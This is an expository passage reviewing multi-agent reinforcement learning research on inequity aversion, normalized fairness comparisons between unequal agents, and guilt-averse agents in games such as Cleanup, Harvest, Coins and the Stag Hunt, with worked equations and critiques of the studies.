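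In Harvest, aversion to being ahead helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. Aversion to being behind helped much more, and a single agent with it was enough. That agent used the fining beam on the others, which then harvested more sustainably. But the fines cancelled much of the gain. Each hit took away 50 points, so fifteen hits would cancel the value of 750 apples. Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient" and note that people in laboratory games also waste a lot through punishment.

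*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) lists collective rewards of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for the inequity-averse agents, compared with 89 and 485 for its own A3C agents. The comparison is rough because the two sets of agents come from different studies. The paper's own method rewards an agent for affecting what others do and doesn't require it to see their rewards. One version of this method reached 392 in Cleanup, and another reached 1,073 in Harvest.

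Jaques and colleagues also report that in Harvest, the group's total reward goes up if one agent never learns to collect apples, because one fewer agent is depleting them. They therefore discarded such runs, and say that Hughes and colleagues did the same. This is sensible, since otherwise a failure to learn would count as cooperation, but it means that the Harvest results describe only groups in which every agent learned to collect apples.

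*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* tested inequity aversion with only two agents and found much less benefit. In a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, inequity-averse pairs earned 0.14 per step and selfish pairs earned 0.12. Both agents cleaned regularly in only two of ten runs. The averse pairs shared their rewards more equally but did not clean more than the selfish pairs, so the free rider mostly left some apples for its partner instead of helping clean the river. In Harvest, with a single random seed, averse pairs earned 0.43 per step, slightly less than the 0.49 of selfish pairs. These results are not strong evidence against the reward trace, because the paper describes its inequity-averse agents as comparing rewards from the previous time step.

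### Early warning and punishment

Hughes and colleagues identify two obstacles to getting agents to look after a river or an orchard. The agents have to find a cooperative arrangement as a group, and each has to connect a selfish act now with harm that comes much later. The researchers argue that inequity aversion helps with both, directly through β and indirectly through α.

The direct route reduces the reward for defecting. An agent that eats while others clean pulls ahead, and the β penalty begins within a few steps, long before apples run short. Hughes and colleagues call this an "early warning system". Without understanding how waste affects apple growth, the agent can learn that being far ahead lowers its reward and that cleaning lets the others catch up.

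The indirect route works through punishment. When another agent defects and pulls ahead, an agent with an α penalty loses reward straight away, which gives it an immediate reason to fire. Suppose the agent has a trace of 0 and a greedy neighbour has a trace of 40, in a group of five. With α = 5, this gap alone reduces the agent's reward by 50 points per step. One hit lowers the neighbour's trace to −10 and the shooter's to −1, and the penalty disappears. If the neighbour keeps eating an apple per step, it takes about eight steps to get ahead again. The shooter loses 1 point by firing but avoids a loss of several hundred.

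Fines can also keep agents from learning to defect. An agent needs practice to become good at a new behaviour. If its first clumsy attempts at defection earn little and other agents fine it, it may never discover that skilled defection would have earned it more reward.

Hughes and colleagues tested the role of timing by delivering the social penalties late. Agents averse to being ahead then no longer cooperated better in Cleanup, and agents averse to being behind no longer policed Harvest effectively. This is the best evidence for the early-warning account. Late penalties add up to the same total as prompt ones, apart from discounting and any penalties that would fall after the episode ends, so a perfectly farsighted agent would have had much the same reason to cooperate. The learning agents did not cooperate, presumably because the penalties no longer arrived close to the actions that caused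 them. The social term therefore changes which behaviour is best, as it does in a matrix game, and also makes that behaviour easier to find.

The same reasoning helps explain why each penalty works in only one of the games. An agent that is behind in Cleanup has no reason to clean, because cleaning grows apples for the agents already ahead of it. It can fine them, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive to them. In Harvest the agents need to hold back, and they do so when they stay away from the orchard to avoid fines.

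Hughes and colleagues think that the β penalty is too noisy to help much in Harvest because it depends on the exact positions of the apples at each moment. Another, simpler reason is probably that inequity aversion responds only to differences between agents. Five agents that deplete the apples at the same rate have equal traces, so none of them receives a penalty. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* likewise concludes that fairness helps less than altruism in Harvest.

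The account of Cleanup is also incomplete, because the β penalty alone doesn't explain why the same two agents would keep cleaning. The penalty gives an agent a reason to clean when it is ahead, but the agents that do most of the cleaning tend to fall behind, and then the penalty no longer applies to them. They may keep cleaning partly for the apples they can eat themselves once the river is clean.

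### How many cooperators are enough

An appendix to Hughes and colleagues' paper gives a short mathematical argument for why aversion to being ahead needs many cooperators. It looks only at the short term, when defecting always pays better. A cooperator earns c and a defector earns d, with d > c, however many others cooperate. If a share p of a large population cooperates, the average payoff is

R̄ = d − p(d − c)

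A defector is therefore p(d − c) above the average. If it dislikes being ahead with weight β, its payoff after the penalty is

d − βp(d − c)

A cooperator is never ahead of anyone, so its payoff is still c. Cooperating is better when c is larger than the defector's reduced payoff, which means that βp(d − c) > d − c. Dividing both sides by d − c leaves βp > 1, or

p > 1/β

Once the share of cooperators exceeds one over the weight, nobody gains by switching to defection, and cooperation sustains itself. Below that share, each cooperator would do better to defect. (The appendix swaps the letters α and β, but here β is still the weight on being ahead.)

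More than half the population has to cooperate if β = 2, and no share is large enough if β is 1 or less. This condition is much harder to meet than in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where a β above 0.4 was enough against a cooperating partner. Defecting in that game gained the player 2 points but put it 5 points ahead, because it also took 3 points from the partner. In the appendix, defecting does no immediate harm to anyone else, so the defector's lead over a cooperator equals its gain, and the penalty can outweigh that gain only if β is above 1.

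The reward trace makes such a large weight possible. At β = 0.05 and without discounting, each apple eventually subtracts 2 points from the reward of an agent that is ahead of everyone, which would put the threshold at one half. With discounting, the penalty is about 1.44 points and the threshold about 70 per cent. This fits the finding that aversion to being ahead works only if enough agents have it. But two regular cleaners out of five is only 40 per cent, so the argument can't fully explain what happened in Cleanup. It leaves out the apples that cleaning produces and assumes that a large share of the population is already cooperating. Hughes and colleagues say that early learning in Cleanup produces several cooperators anyway, but that in Harvest it produces defectors.

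For aversion to being behind, the appendix assumes that both kinds of player lose in proportion to how far cooperators are below the average, which is (1 − p)(d − c). Cooperators lose k₁ times this amount because they dislike being behind, and defectors lose k₂ times this amount, mainly through fines. Cooperating is then better when

(k₂ − k₁)(1 − p) > 1

This condition is easiest to meet when cooperators are rare. If k₂ − k₁ = 4, cooperating is better until three quarters of the population cooperates, and after that defecting is better. Punishment can therefore start cooperation in a population of defectors, which matches the result that one punisher was enough in Harvest. The appendix requires only that k₂ be larger than k₁, but cooperation starts only if the difference is more than 1.

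The argument depends on defectors losing more than cooperators, which the appendix assumes without deriving. The formula for the subjective reward gives an agent a reason to fire at whoever is ahead, whether or not that agent is a defector. Hughes and colleagues offer two reasons why defectors might still get most of the fines. In Harvest, an agent that keeps away from the punisher also keeps away from the apples, so avoiding fines is a form of cooperation. Punishers may also avoid firing at one another because the target could retaliate.

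The assumption doesn't always hold. In a 2026 re-test by Mohamed and colleagues, seven inequity-averse agents that could see each other's true rewards had an average collective return of −1,935 in Harvest, compared with 211 for agents without a social term. Results varied enormously between runs, but the average was so far below zero that agents in at least some runs must have been firing at one another heavily.

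### Limits of the method

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", because a selfish agent can free-ride on their cleaning. They also note that the designer has to choose the mixture of agents, and that the right mixture depends on the game. One punisher was enough in Harvest, while Cleanup needed many agents averse to being ahead. They expect this choice to matter most in games where agents have unequal opportunities. Demir and colleagues later found that comparing raw rewards in such games can encourage defection.

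The third limit is that the trace records only what agents have already earned. In a game with a lot of chance, an agent may be penalized for being ahead when it was only lucky. One obvious remedy is to compare what agents can expect to earn in future, which Wang and colleagues tried in Cleanup and Harvest. They replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network that turned information about all the agents into an extra reward, and used simulated evolution to set its weights. One version received the agents' reward traces, and another received their estimates of future return. The version using estimates generally performed worse and was less stable, probably because agents estimate future return poorly until they have learned a good deal.

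The backward-looking version did as well as hand-set inequity aversion when all five agents shared one network that had evolved to raise the group's total return. The evolved weights differed between Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, a simple network was enough, which Wang and colleagues interpret as agents finding it rewarding when others earn rewards. In Harvest, the network's two main weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents there also had to respond to others taking too much. Values of α and β that work in one game may therefore not work in another.

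## Fair comparison between agents that are not alike

Inequity aversion treats a gap in earnings as a sign that one agent is cooperating less than another. This makes sense for identical agents, but two agents that behave the same way can earn different amounts if one gets more reward per apple or has a more powerful beam. Demir and colleagues found that inequity penalties can encourage defection in such cases. They also cite experiments in which people cooperated less when payoffs were unequal, partly because the disadvantaged players tended to defect more.

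### The prisoner with a record

Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison, counted as negative numbers. The second prisoner has a prior conviction, which adds five years to every sentence.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each prisoner saves one year by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the second prisoner defects while the first cooperates, the second gets five years and the first gets three. The defector has exploited the cooperator but still serves two years more, so comparing their sentences makes the defector look like the victim.

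Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives a bad result with these payoffs. The second prisoner is always behind. Defecting gains it one year directly and narrows the gap by three, which avoids a penalty of 3α, so the more it dislikes being behind, the more attractive defection becomes. The first prisoner is always ahead, and cooperating narrows its lead by three years. If its β is above 1/3, it cooperates whatever the second prisoner does, and the only equilibrium is for the first to cooperate and the second to defect.

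Demir and colleagues instead compare where each prisoner stands within its own range of payoffs. They take a prisoner's payoff, subtract its lowest payoff, and divide by the difference between its highest and lowest. The first prisoner's payoffs run from −3 to 0, so mutual cooperation scores (−1 + 3)/3 = 0.67. The second prisoner's run from −8 to −5, so mutual cooperation scores (−6 + 8)/3, which is also 0.67.

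| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| First defects | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Agents that behave alike now get equal scores, and a defector scores higher than the cooperator it exploits. The scores affect only the social term, so the agents' own payoffs are unchanged. A prisoner who exploits a cooperator saves one year but incurs a penalty of β, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium if both prisoners have a β above 1. This threshold is three times the earlier one because a score gap of 1 now represents three years.

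The correction is exact here because the two prisoners' payoffs differ only by a constant. It is also exact if one player's payoffs are a multiple of the other's, but it is not exact in general. Demir and colleagues list four asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas from earlier studies, and the formula gives two cooperators equal scores in only two of them. In one of the others, the first player's payoffs range from 2 to 13 and the second's from 2 to 15, and mutual cooperation gives them 10 and 13. Their scores are 0.73 and 0.85, so the second player would be penalized for being ahead even though both cooperate.

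### Three changes to the social term

In longer games, agents don't have a table of their possible payoffs. Demir and colleagues therefore have each agent record the highest and lowest values that its reward trace has reached so far. The normalized trace is

ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

Suppose one agent gets a reward of 1.5 per apple, another gets 0.5, and both eat one apple on every step. With the paper's settings (γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9), their traces approach 13.8 and 4.6. The gap between the raw traces approaches 9.2, while both normalized traces approach 1.

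The second change multiplies each agent's social weights, α and β, by a factor φ specific to that agent. Agents whose actions have larger effects are supposed to get a larger φ. Demir and colleagues compare this to progressive taxation, in contrast to a flat tax, which takes the same amount from everyone but is a heavier burden on people with low incomes.

The third change removes the need for agents to observe everyone's trace at every step. Each agent sees only the 11-by-11 area around it and keeps an estimate of every other agent's normalized trace, with the time of its last update. When an agent sees another, it copies the other's current value. For agents out of view, it copies the most recent estimate held by the agents it can see. Information about a distant agent can therefore spread through the group.

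This still requires agents to report their traces truthfully. Normalizing at least limits the effect of a false report, because no agent can report more than 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives a similar reason for normalizing people's utilities, which is that nobody can overshadow the others by reporting extremely high ones.

### Unequal rewards and unequal powers

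Demir and colleagues tested these changes on independent learners in Coins and in a ten-agent Harvest, where agents can zap one another with the 25-step time-out beam. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return from each action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They tested both inequity aversion and social value orientation with an equal split as the target, which penalizes an agent when its trace differs from the others' average.

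In the first version of Coins, one agent got 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. The high-reward agent lost 3 whenever its partner took one of its coins, and the low-reward agent lost 1. Without a social term, both took every coin they could, and their average return fell to zero because each agent's losses cancel its gains when it gets half the coins of each colour. Plain inequity aversion helped somewhat, though less with the high-reward agent. With the corrected version, both agents learned to take only their own coins, and learned this faster. The plain equal-split target was barely better than no social term, but unequal rewards may not be the main reason, since it also did worse than inequity aversion when the agents were identical.

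In Harvest, five agents got a reward of 1.5 per apple and five got 0.5. Under plain inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalties for being behind. If all ten agents ate on every step, each low-reward agent would be 9.2 behind each of the five high-reward agents among the other nine. With the paper's α of 3, it would lose about 15 points per step, thirty times what it earned from an apple. This doesn't fully explain why the agents stood still, because eating would have narrowed the gap. Perhaps they never learned that eating helped because the penalties were so large whatever they did.

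With the equal-split target, both types of agent zapped equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting them. An agent out of play for 25 steps earns nothing and loses about 94 per cent of its trace, so a single zap removes most of the gap. The social term therefore gave the low-reward agents a reason to attack, although it was meant to encourage cooperation. In the corrected versions, the low-reward agents went back to harvesting and the difference in time out of play disappeared.

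The other two games gave agents equal rewards but unequal powers. In Harvest, five agents had a wider beam. Plain inequity aversion raised returns and reduced zapping compared with no social term, but it widened the difference between the two types. The corrected version removed that difference. In Coins, when one particular agent took its partner's coin, only coins of that agent's own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. Among selfish agents, this handicapped it, because the partner took most of the new coins. The corrected agents again learned to cooperate faster than those with plain inequity aversion.

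These results are good evidence that the three changes together outperform the plain methods, but they don't show which change matters most. The corrected agents also had extra weights for the designers to tune. For inequity aversion in Coins, φ ranged from 4 to 13.5, so every agent's social weights rose, including those of the less influential ones. Part of the increase probably only offsets the smaller size of normalized gaps. Coins also can't show whether passing estimates helps, because both agents can see the whole board.

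### When an agent's past sets its scale

The prisoners' ranges came from a table of possible payoffs, but a learning agent's range comes from what it has earned. Demir and colleagues don't examine what happens if that history was unlucky or unfair, but their formula implies some odd results.

In Harvest, one of two identical agents might keep zapping the other away from the apples. Suppose the victim's trace has peaked at 2 and the aggressor's at 8. When both are at their peaks, each scores 1 and neither is penalized. If the aggressor's trace then falls to 4, it scores 0.5, while the victim still scores 1 with a trace of 2. The victim is now penalized for being ahead and the aggressor for being behind, which gives the aggressor another reason to zap.

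In standard Coins, a single theft can lower the victim's trace to −2. Suppose two agents have each reached a high of 1 and both now have traces of 0. The one that was never robbed has a range of 0 to 1 and scores 0. The other has a range of −2 to 1, so it scores 0.67 and counts as better off because of its past loss.

Luck has similar effects. After a lucky streak, an agent's ordinary trace looks low, while an agent that has never been lucky always seems close to its best. An agent that could earn more but doesn't try looks the same as one that can't. If the record restarts with each episode, a few early events set the scale, and the formula divides by zero until the trace first changes. If the record continues through training, one unusual streak can distort the comparison for a long time.

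The paper's appendix contains some evidence that ranges depend on behaviour. In the Coins game with unequal powers, one agent had a wider range than its partner although both earned 1 per coin. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the agent's defections, which led its partner to defect too. They report that ranges settled quickly during training. This makes the comparison more stable, but it could also preserve an early pattern of exploitation.

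Economists and philosophers call the same kind of scaling the zero-one rule, and they have long debated using it to compare people's preferences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote in 1970 that the case for calling the rule fair was "dubious" because other scales are just as symmetrical. The paper itself objects that the rule considers only the best and worst values. It favours equalizing the variance, which measures how spread out all the values are. For learning agents, equalizing the variance would reduce the effect of a single lucky streak, but it would still measure an exploited agent against its own poor record.

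Sen's later work supports Demir and colleagues' starting point but also suggests a problem with their solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains Sen's argument that equal resources can leave people with unequal opportunities. For example, someone who has to spend much of their money on a wheelchair has less left for everything else. But Sen also found that deprived people may lower their expectations, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to what they need. A range learned under exploitation is a poor guide for much the same reason. Designers could instead measure each agent's range in separate trials with cooperative partners, but they would need to know in advance which partners are cooperative.

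### Who sets the influence weights

The designers set the weight φ by hand for each type of agent, according to the game and how unequal the agents are. Demir and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn these weights. They give two reasons for a larger φ, an agent's advantages and the size of its effect on others, but these can conflict. In Coins with unequal rewards, when the low-reward agent takes its partner's coin, it gains 0.5 and the partner loses 3. When the high-reward agent does the same, it gains 1.5 and its partner loses 1. The low-reward agent makes its partner lose three times as much, yet its φ for inequity aversion is 4, compared with 12 for the high-reward agent.

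When the high-reward agent takes its partner's coin, the collective return rises by 0.5, the same as if the partner had picked it up. Holding back therefore changes who gets the reward but doesn't raise the collective return. Whether the high-reward agent should hold back depends on what shares are fair, which the collective return doesn't measure.

People's answers to such questions can depend on their own position. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, ran experiments with more than 1,600 participants. In one game, two players received 36 and 12 units per round, and each got a reward of 20 if together they contributed 24. Unequal endowments lowered the total payoff in games of this kind. If both players give 12, the richer ends up with 44 and the poorer with 20. If both give half of what they have, they end up with 38 and 26. The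 researchers point out that richer players may prefer equal amounts and poorer players equal proportions. A designer who chooses φ settles such a dispute on the agents' behalf. If the agents had different owners, each would have a reason to want a low φ for its own agent and a high φ for everyone else's.

Another approach avoids individual weights by giving all agents a single fair objective. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticize both the original inequity-averse method and the corrected one because their rewards depend on history. In a Markov game, rewards should depend only on the current state and actions, but with a reward trace, the penalty for the same apple can depend on who ate what earlier. Recording each agent's range adds more history.

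Their agents maximize a sum in which gains count for more when they go to agents with lower expected returns. One parameter controls how much more. At 0 the agents maximize the total return, and as the parameter grows, the sum depends increasingly on the poorest agent alone. At 1 they maximize the sum of the logarithms of their returns. Tripling one agent's rewards then adds a constant to the sum, so it doesn't change which joint policy is best (apart from the effect of a constant that the method adds to each return). But logarithms don't cancel a fixed disadvantage like the prisoner's extra five years. In Cleanup and Harvest, the fair versions achieved higher total returns and fairer outcomes than similar algorithms that maximized the total directly. However, the agents aren't independent learners anymore, because each one's training depends on everyone's returns, and a designer still has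 to choose how much fairness counts.

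## Guilt as aversion to disappointing a partner

Guilt aversion uses what agents have earned but also needs an estimate of what a partner expected, whereas inequity aversion, even in its corrected form, uses only earnings. A hunter who goes after hares disappoints a partner who was counting on help with a stag, but not one who never expected the hunter to come. An agent estimates its partner's expectation from the payoffs of the game and two beliefs, one about what the partner will do and one about what the partner thinks the agent will do.

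In psychological games, payoffs depend on players' beliefs, so expectations alone can determine the outcome. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a player submits a proposal that is sent at random to one of two reviewers. The first reviewer gets 1 for rejecting the proposal, or six times the probability of acceptance it thinks the proposer expects for accepting it. The second reviewer always prefers to reject. If everyone expects the first reviewer to reject, accepting is worth 0 to that reviewer, so it rejects. If everyone expects the first reviewer to accept, the proposer puts the chance of success at one half, so accepting is worth 3 and the reviewer accepts. Both outcomes are equilibria. The proposer does worse in the second, scoring −1 rather than 0, because the second reviewer still rejects.

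Learning agents can't count on everyone's beliefs being correct, as these equilibria require, because they form their expectations while everyone's behaviour is still changing.

### How the agent forms its beliefs

Nguyen and colleagues were the first to give this kind of guilt to reinforcement learners, in 2020. (Evolutionary models such as *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* instead study how guilt-prone strategies spread through a population.) Their agent, called ToMAGA, treats every policy as either cooperative or uncooperative. It keeps two beliefs. One is p, the probability that its partner's policy is cooperative. The other is q, the probability that, in the agent's view, the partner assigns to the agent's own policy being cooperative. After each episode it updates them in four steps:

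1. The agent predicts which kind of policy its partner used, assuming that the partner believes q and wants only to maximize its own reward.
2. It checks the prediction and adjusts its confidence k, a number between 0 and 1. With a learning rate η, the new confidence is (1 − η)k + η after a correct prediction and (1 − η)k after a wrong one.
3. It moves p towards the prediction. The new value is (1 − k)p + k if it predicted cooperation and (1 − k)p if it predicted defection.
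4. It moves q in the same way towards what it has just done itself, since the partner saw that too.

The partner's actual behaviour affects p only through the confidence k. If the agent's predictions keep failing, k shrinks and both beliefs almost stop changing.

From these beliefs the agent calculates how much its partner expects to earn:

φ = pq·h + p(1 − q)·g + (1 − p)q·c + (1 − p)(1 − q)·m

Here each player gets h if both cooperate and m if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets g and the defector gets c. Once the partner has earned rⱼ, the agent's reward for learning is

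rᵢ − θ·max(0, φ − rⱼ)

This leaves out Battigalli and Dufwenberg's correction for unavoidable shortfalls, so the agent can also incur a penalty when its partner's own choice caused the shortfall.

In a one-shot game, the agent keeps a value for each action. After acting, it moves that action's value towards the penalized reward plus a discounted estimate of the most it can expect next time, given p. For longer games, Nguyen and colleagues replace these values with neural networks trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that keeps each change to the policy small.

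### When guilt removes the bad equilibrium

In the main example, two players who hunt stag together get h = 40 each, and two who trap hares get m = 20 each. If only one hunts stag, that player gets g = 0 and the other gets c = 30.

Guilt can remove the bad equilibrium, in which both agents trap hares, only if it makes an agent hunt stag even when its partner traps hares. That choice lowers the agent's own reward from 20 to 0 and raises its partner's from 20 to 30.

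Suppose the partner expects φ, somewhere between 20 and 30. If the agent traps hares too, the partner gets 20 and the agent's penalized reward is 20 − θ(φ − 20). If it hunts stag, the partner gets 30, nobody is disappointed, and the agent's reward is 0. Hunting stag is therefore better when θ is above 20/(φ − 20). If φ is above 30, the partner is disappointed either way, and any θ above 2 is enough. Both cases fit into one condition:

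θ > 20 / (min(φ, 30) − 20)

At φ = 25, θ must be above 4. At φ = 20 or less, no θ works, because a partner who gets 20 has received at least what it expected.

φ depends on the two beliefs, p and q. If they are equal, φ simplifies to 30p² − 10p + 20, which is above 20 only if p is above one third.

| p and q | φ | θ needed to remove the bad equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.2 | no value works |
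| 0.33 | 20 | no value works |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | above 8 |
| 0.61 | 25 | above 4 |
| 0.8 | 31.2 | above 2 |

If q = 0, then φ = 20 − 20p, which is never above 20. Guilt therefore can't start cooperation where nobody expects it.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that agents with low expectations first have to raise them during training. Random exploration can do this, because an agent that happens to hunt stag assumes that its partner noticed and increases its own q. If it is also sure that the partner will stick to hares, φ is 20 + 10q. In their experiment with this payoff table, they set θ to 200. At that weight φ only has to exceed 20.1, so a q just above 0.01 is enough. At q = 0.1, trapping a hare earns 20 but incurs 200 in guilt. This sensitivity to small expectations probably explains why some pairs manage to cooperate from a poor start.

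The condition also requires that hunting stag alone helps a partner who is trapping hares. Here, it raises the partner's reward from 20 to 30. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's Stag Hunt, foraging gives a reward of 1 whatever the other player does, so hunting stag alone doesn't help the partner. The lone hunter therefore has no disappointment to prevent, and no value of θ removes the bad equilibrium.

### Experiments with hunters

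Nguyen and colleagues first had pairs of agents play the payoff-table game for 500 steps, starting from many different probabilities of cooperating. They compared the full agent with a guilt-averse agent that never updated q. The full agents cooperated more, especially when both players started with a low probability of cooperating. This fits the account above, since an agent with a fixed q can't take into account that its own behaviour has given its partner reason to expect cooperation.

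A stag hunt tournament with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1 matched agents at random for 5,000 rounds. Groups of guilt-averse agents earned more than groups of Pavlov agents, which become more likely to hunt stag after both players make the same choice and less likely after they make different ones. Adding one guilt-averse agent to a small group of Pavlov agents also raised the group's earnings. In larger groups, agents that modelled their partners' beliefs but had no guilt aversion learned to cooperate much more slowly than guilt-averse agents, so the belief model alone doesn't explain the result.

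The next game put two PPO-trained agents on a four-by-four grid with a moving stag and stationary hares. Each agent got a reward of 4 if they caught the stag together and 2 if they caught hares at the same time. An agent that caught a hare alone got 3, and the other got nothing. Selfish agents failed to learn to cooperate, and they settled on hares very early when they started near them. Inequity-averse agents and both kinds of guilt-averse agent learned to catch the stag from either starting position. These three did about equally well when they started near the stag, but when they started near the hares, the full guilt-averse agents learned fastest of the three and the inequity-averse agents slowest.

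Island is a more complicated game, in which agents have to attack a beast that can attack them back. Killing it gives a reward of 300, and an agent that collects a treasure gets 10 for itself. Nguyen and colleagues added belief-based guilt to agents that already had an exploration bonus for influencing each other. The guilt-averse pairs discovered the joint attack sooner and divided their time near the beast more evenly. Guilt also improved the team's performance with four agents. Each agent has to track what every other agent believes about every player, so the number of beliefs grows quickly with the size of the group.

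All these experiments give the agents information that they would not normally have. After each episode, both agents learn whether each policy was cooperative. In Island, for example, an agent counts as cooperative if it attacked the beast at least once. It isn't obvious what the equivalent would be in Cleanup, where an agent might clean for ten steps and eat for the other 990. To calculate φ, the agents also need to know what their partner earns from each combination of policies.

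A second limit is that all the games are versions of the Stag Hunt, where the obstacle to cooperation is fear, not greed. In theory, strong enough guilt can also overcome greed, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. But the belief updates would work badly in that game, because the agent assumes that its partner is selfish, and a selfish partner always defects there. If the partner cooperates out of guilt, the prediction fails every time and the agent's confidence falls towards zero. Its beliefs then stop changing, so it cannot recognize that its partner is guilt-averse too.

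### Taking the weight from people

Nguyen and colleagues chose θ by hand, whereas Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure it in people. They used data from a brain-scanning experiment by Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026), reported in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*. Participants repeatedly chose between a safe sum and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. Sometimes they chose for themselves alone, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner seemed to choose for both. Participants rated their happiness every few trials.

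When their partner got the low outcome, participants were less happy if they had chosen the lottery themselves. Gädeke and colleagues interpret this as guilt, although they didn't ask participants which emotion they felt. The difference is hard to explain as inequity aversion, because the payoffs were the same whoever had chosen. A model that took account of who made the choice also predicted happiness somewhat better than one based on who had earned more.

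Mehta and Shah used records from 40 participants to estimate how much further happiness fell when the participant was responsible for the partner's bad outcome. Their estimate was 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39 and a one-sided p-value of 0.44. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −13 to 16, so the data are compatible with strong guilt, no guilt, or the opposite of guilt. Gädeke and colleagues used a different statistical model and found a clear effect in the scanned group (p = 0.0045). The effect is therefore probably real, but Mehta and Shah's estimate is too imprecise to set the weight of a guilt penalty. They acknowledge that it isn't significant and treat it as a starting assumption about the penalty's size.

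The units are also a problem. The 1.118 is in points on a 0-to-100 happiness scale per bad outcome, but Mehta and Shah use it as the number of reward points an agent loses for each point its partner falls short. Nothing in the experiment links the two units, and rating happiness from 0 to 10 would have given a weight of about 0.11.

Their agents play a similar game of 20 rounds, taking turns to choose for both players. If the decider picks the lottery and the partner gets less than the lottery's average payoff, the decider's reward falls by the weight times the difference. The agent uses this average as its benchmark and doesn't form any belief about what its partner expects. On average, the penalty works like extra caution about risk. The low outcome is typically about 15 points below the average and comes up half the time, so the penalty lowers the decider's expected reward from the lottery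 by about 7.5 points at a weight of 1 and 8.4 at a weight of 1.118.

| Weight | Share of safe choices | Welfare | Difference between the agents' returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.101 | 22.7 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 | 1.78 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 | 18.4 | 1.55 |
| People choosing for two | 0.484 | | |

Mehta and Shah conclude that the weight derived from people brings agents closest to human choices. The evidence for this is thin, because they trained each version only once, with the same random seed. The thousand test episodes show how much a trained pair's behaviour varies between episodes, but not how much it would vary between training runs. The gap between 0.398 and 0.459 might well be luck, since the two weights differ by less than a point in average penalty.

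Even if the figures are exact, they don't show that 1.118 is the weight that best matches people. Safe choices became more common with every increase in the weight, and people chose the safe option more often than any of the agents, so 1.118, the largest weight tested, had to come closest. A weight of 1.2 might have matched people better. Testing a dozen weights with several seeds each would have shown which weight matched best.

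The human figure of 0.484 is also a doubtful target. In the scanned group, participants chose the lottery about as often for themselves alone as for themselves and a partner (p = 0.82 for the difference). A separate group outside the scanner was slightly more cautious when choosing for two. Guilt clearly affected how people felt about bad outcomes but had little effect on their choices. The 0.484 therefore mostly reflects ordinary caution about money, whereas an agent that needs a guilt penalty to reach the same figure does so for a different reason.

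The selfish agents scored highest on welfare, the sum of both agents' returns. This makes sense because the game isn't a social dilemma. Both players face the same options, so the option with the higher average payoff for the decider is also better on average for the partner. Guilt makes the decider pass up good lotteries for the partner's sake, even though the partner would, on average, have gained from them. It does make payoffs more equal, since the safe option pays both players the same. The reported totals may include the guilt penalties. Adding these back would give about 21.3 for the weight of 1.118, still below the selfish agents, but 23.2 for the weight of 1, slightly above them. In either case, the experiment is about imitating people's choices and gives no evidence that guilt helps agents cooperate.

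### Penalties that don't wait for expectations

If guilt can't start cooperation where nobody expects it, one remedy is to measure the partner's shortfall from a fixed standard. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an AI agent minimize its "altruistic regret", the amount by which its partner earns less than it would in an efficient equilibrium. An equilibrium is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. If there are several, the one that is worst for the partner sets the standard. In the Stag Hunt above, the standard is 40 whatever the players believe, so penalizing the agent for this regret would remove the bad equilibrium at any weight above 2. The agent no longer needs to guess its partner's beliefs, but it still has to know its partner's payoffs.

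An agent can also do what others expect without caring about their payoffs. *ELIGN* (2022) rewards agents for acting as their neighbours would predict, which helps when several agents must spread out over several goals. In a social dilemma, this reward could encourage defection, since an agent whose neighbours expect it to defect would earn a bonus for doing so.

Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri (2024), in *Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation through Implicit Responsibility*, penalize an agent for missing a chance to help. Their example is a person who finds a stunned pigeon and feels obliged to put it somewhere safe, although nobody has asked or expects them to. An agent has an implicit responsibility when another agent can't achieve its goals without help, the first agent can help, and the first agent can perceive both facts.

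They tested this with two agents collecting berries on a four-by-four grid. Each berry gives a reward of 0.1. An agent without a berry to eat runs out of energy after two steps and can't move. It dies six steps later unless the other agent throws it a berry. The potential helper is responsible only if it has a berry to spare and could reach another on its remaining energy. If the opportunity passes and the partner hasn't recovered, the helper loses 0.9, as much as it earns from nine berries. Collins (2025), in *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes this penalty as "analogous to models of guilt or regret".

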